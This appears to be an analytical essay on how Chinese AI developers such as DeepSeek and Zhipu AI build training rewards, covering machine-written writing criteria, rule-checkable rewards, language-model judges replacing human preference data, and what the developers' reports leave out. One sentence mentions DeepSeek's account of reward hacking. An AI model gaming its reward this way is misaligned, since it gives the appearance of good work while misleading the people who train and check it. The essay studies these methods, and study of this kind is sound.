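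In *Writer-R1* (2026), Qwen3-32B supplied criteria for about 19,000 writing prompts, and a small model learned to write similar criteria. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised its answers using the small model's criteria, the revised answers scored 0.864, compared with 0.838 using human-curated criteria. The two sets of criteria did equally well with the older DeepSeek-V3. By the paper's measure, machine-written criteria can therefore guide revision at least as well as human-curated ones. A blind comparison could settle whether readers would notice the 0.026 improvement.

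### What checkable rewards can't check

For mathematics and competitive programming, DeepSeek's reports largely support the common view that checkable rewards have replaced human preferences. However, R1's training left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too difficult to determine automatically.

DeepSeek reports that R1's reinforcement learning data included about 80,000 rule-checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science and logic. It also included 66,000 general prompts, ranging from creative writing to role-play, that rules could not check. DeepSeek says a reliable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. For such tasks, it used human-made examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

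Many ordinary requests involve both facts that a program can check and judgments that it can't. For example, it can check the compensation owed to a dismissed worker, but not whether the worker should accept less to avoid a dispute with a former boss. It also can't decide how bluntly a chatbot should tell someone that their parents may be right about the café. People disagree about these judgments for reasons that better checking won't remove.

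Chinese developers now seem to rely less on large collections of human comparisons. Zhipu AI reported more than 220,000 comparisons, but DeepSeek's R1 took its helpfulness labels from a language model, and V4 used a "minimal" number of human annotations. Replacing human preferences with those of language models is risky in Chinese, because all fourteen general models in Ying and colleagues' test mostly chose the advertisements that Chinese annotators liked less. V4 wasn't among them, and its training as a judge may have made it better at such choices.

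### What the reports leave out

Developers choose what to publish and have reasons to report methods that worked and omit those that failed. DeepSeek's account of reward hacking is unusually candid, but it gives only one example. DeepSeek's practices also don't show what Alibaba, Moonshot AI or today's Zhipu AI do, since those companies may divide the work between people, rules and judges differently.

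The developers say little about whose preferences their reward models learn from. Hou and colleagues explain what their annotators considered, but not where the annotators came from or how often they agreed. DeepSeek reports that it trained R1's safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe under predefined guidelines. Its account of the model doesn't include those guidelines, so readers can't compare them with the Chinese standards on labelling.

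This also makes it hard to trace a chatbot's political or moral answers to its reward model. R1 learned from web pages and books, then from about 800,000 example answers, then from the helpfulness and safety models. DeepSeek also evaluates it with and without a separate risk control system. Comparing R1's answers with those of its base model would measure the combined effect of several of these influences. To isolate the effect of preference training, DeepSeek would have to repeat the last stage without the preference rewards and ask both versions the same Chinese questions.

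Testing V4's judge would take less work because DeepSeek already has human verdicts on pairs of answers to 30 professional tasks in Chinese. It could run the judge on the same pairs and publish how often the judge agrees with the human verdicts, ideally using a larger set that includes letters, advertisements and family advice.
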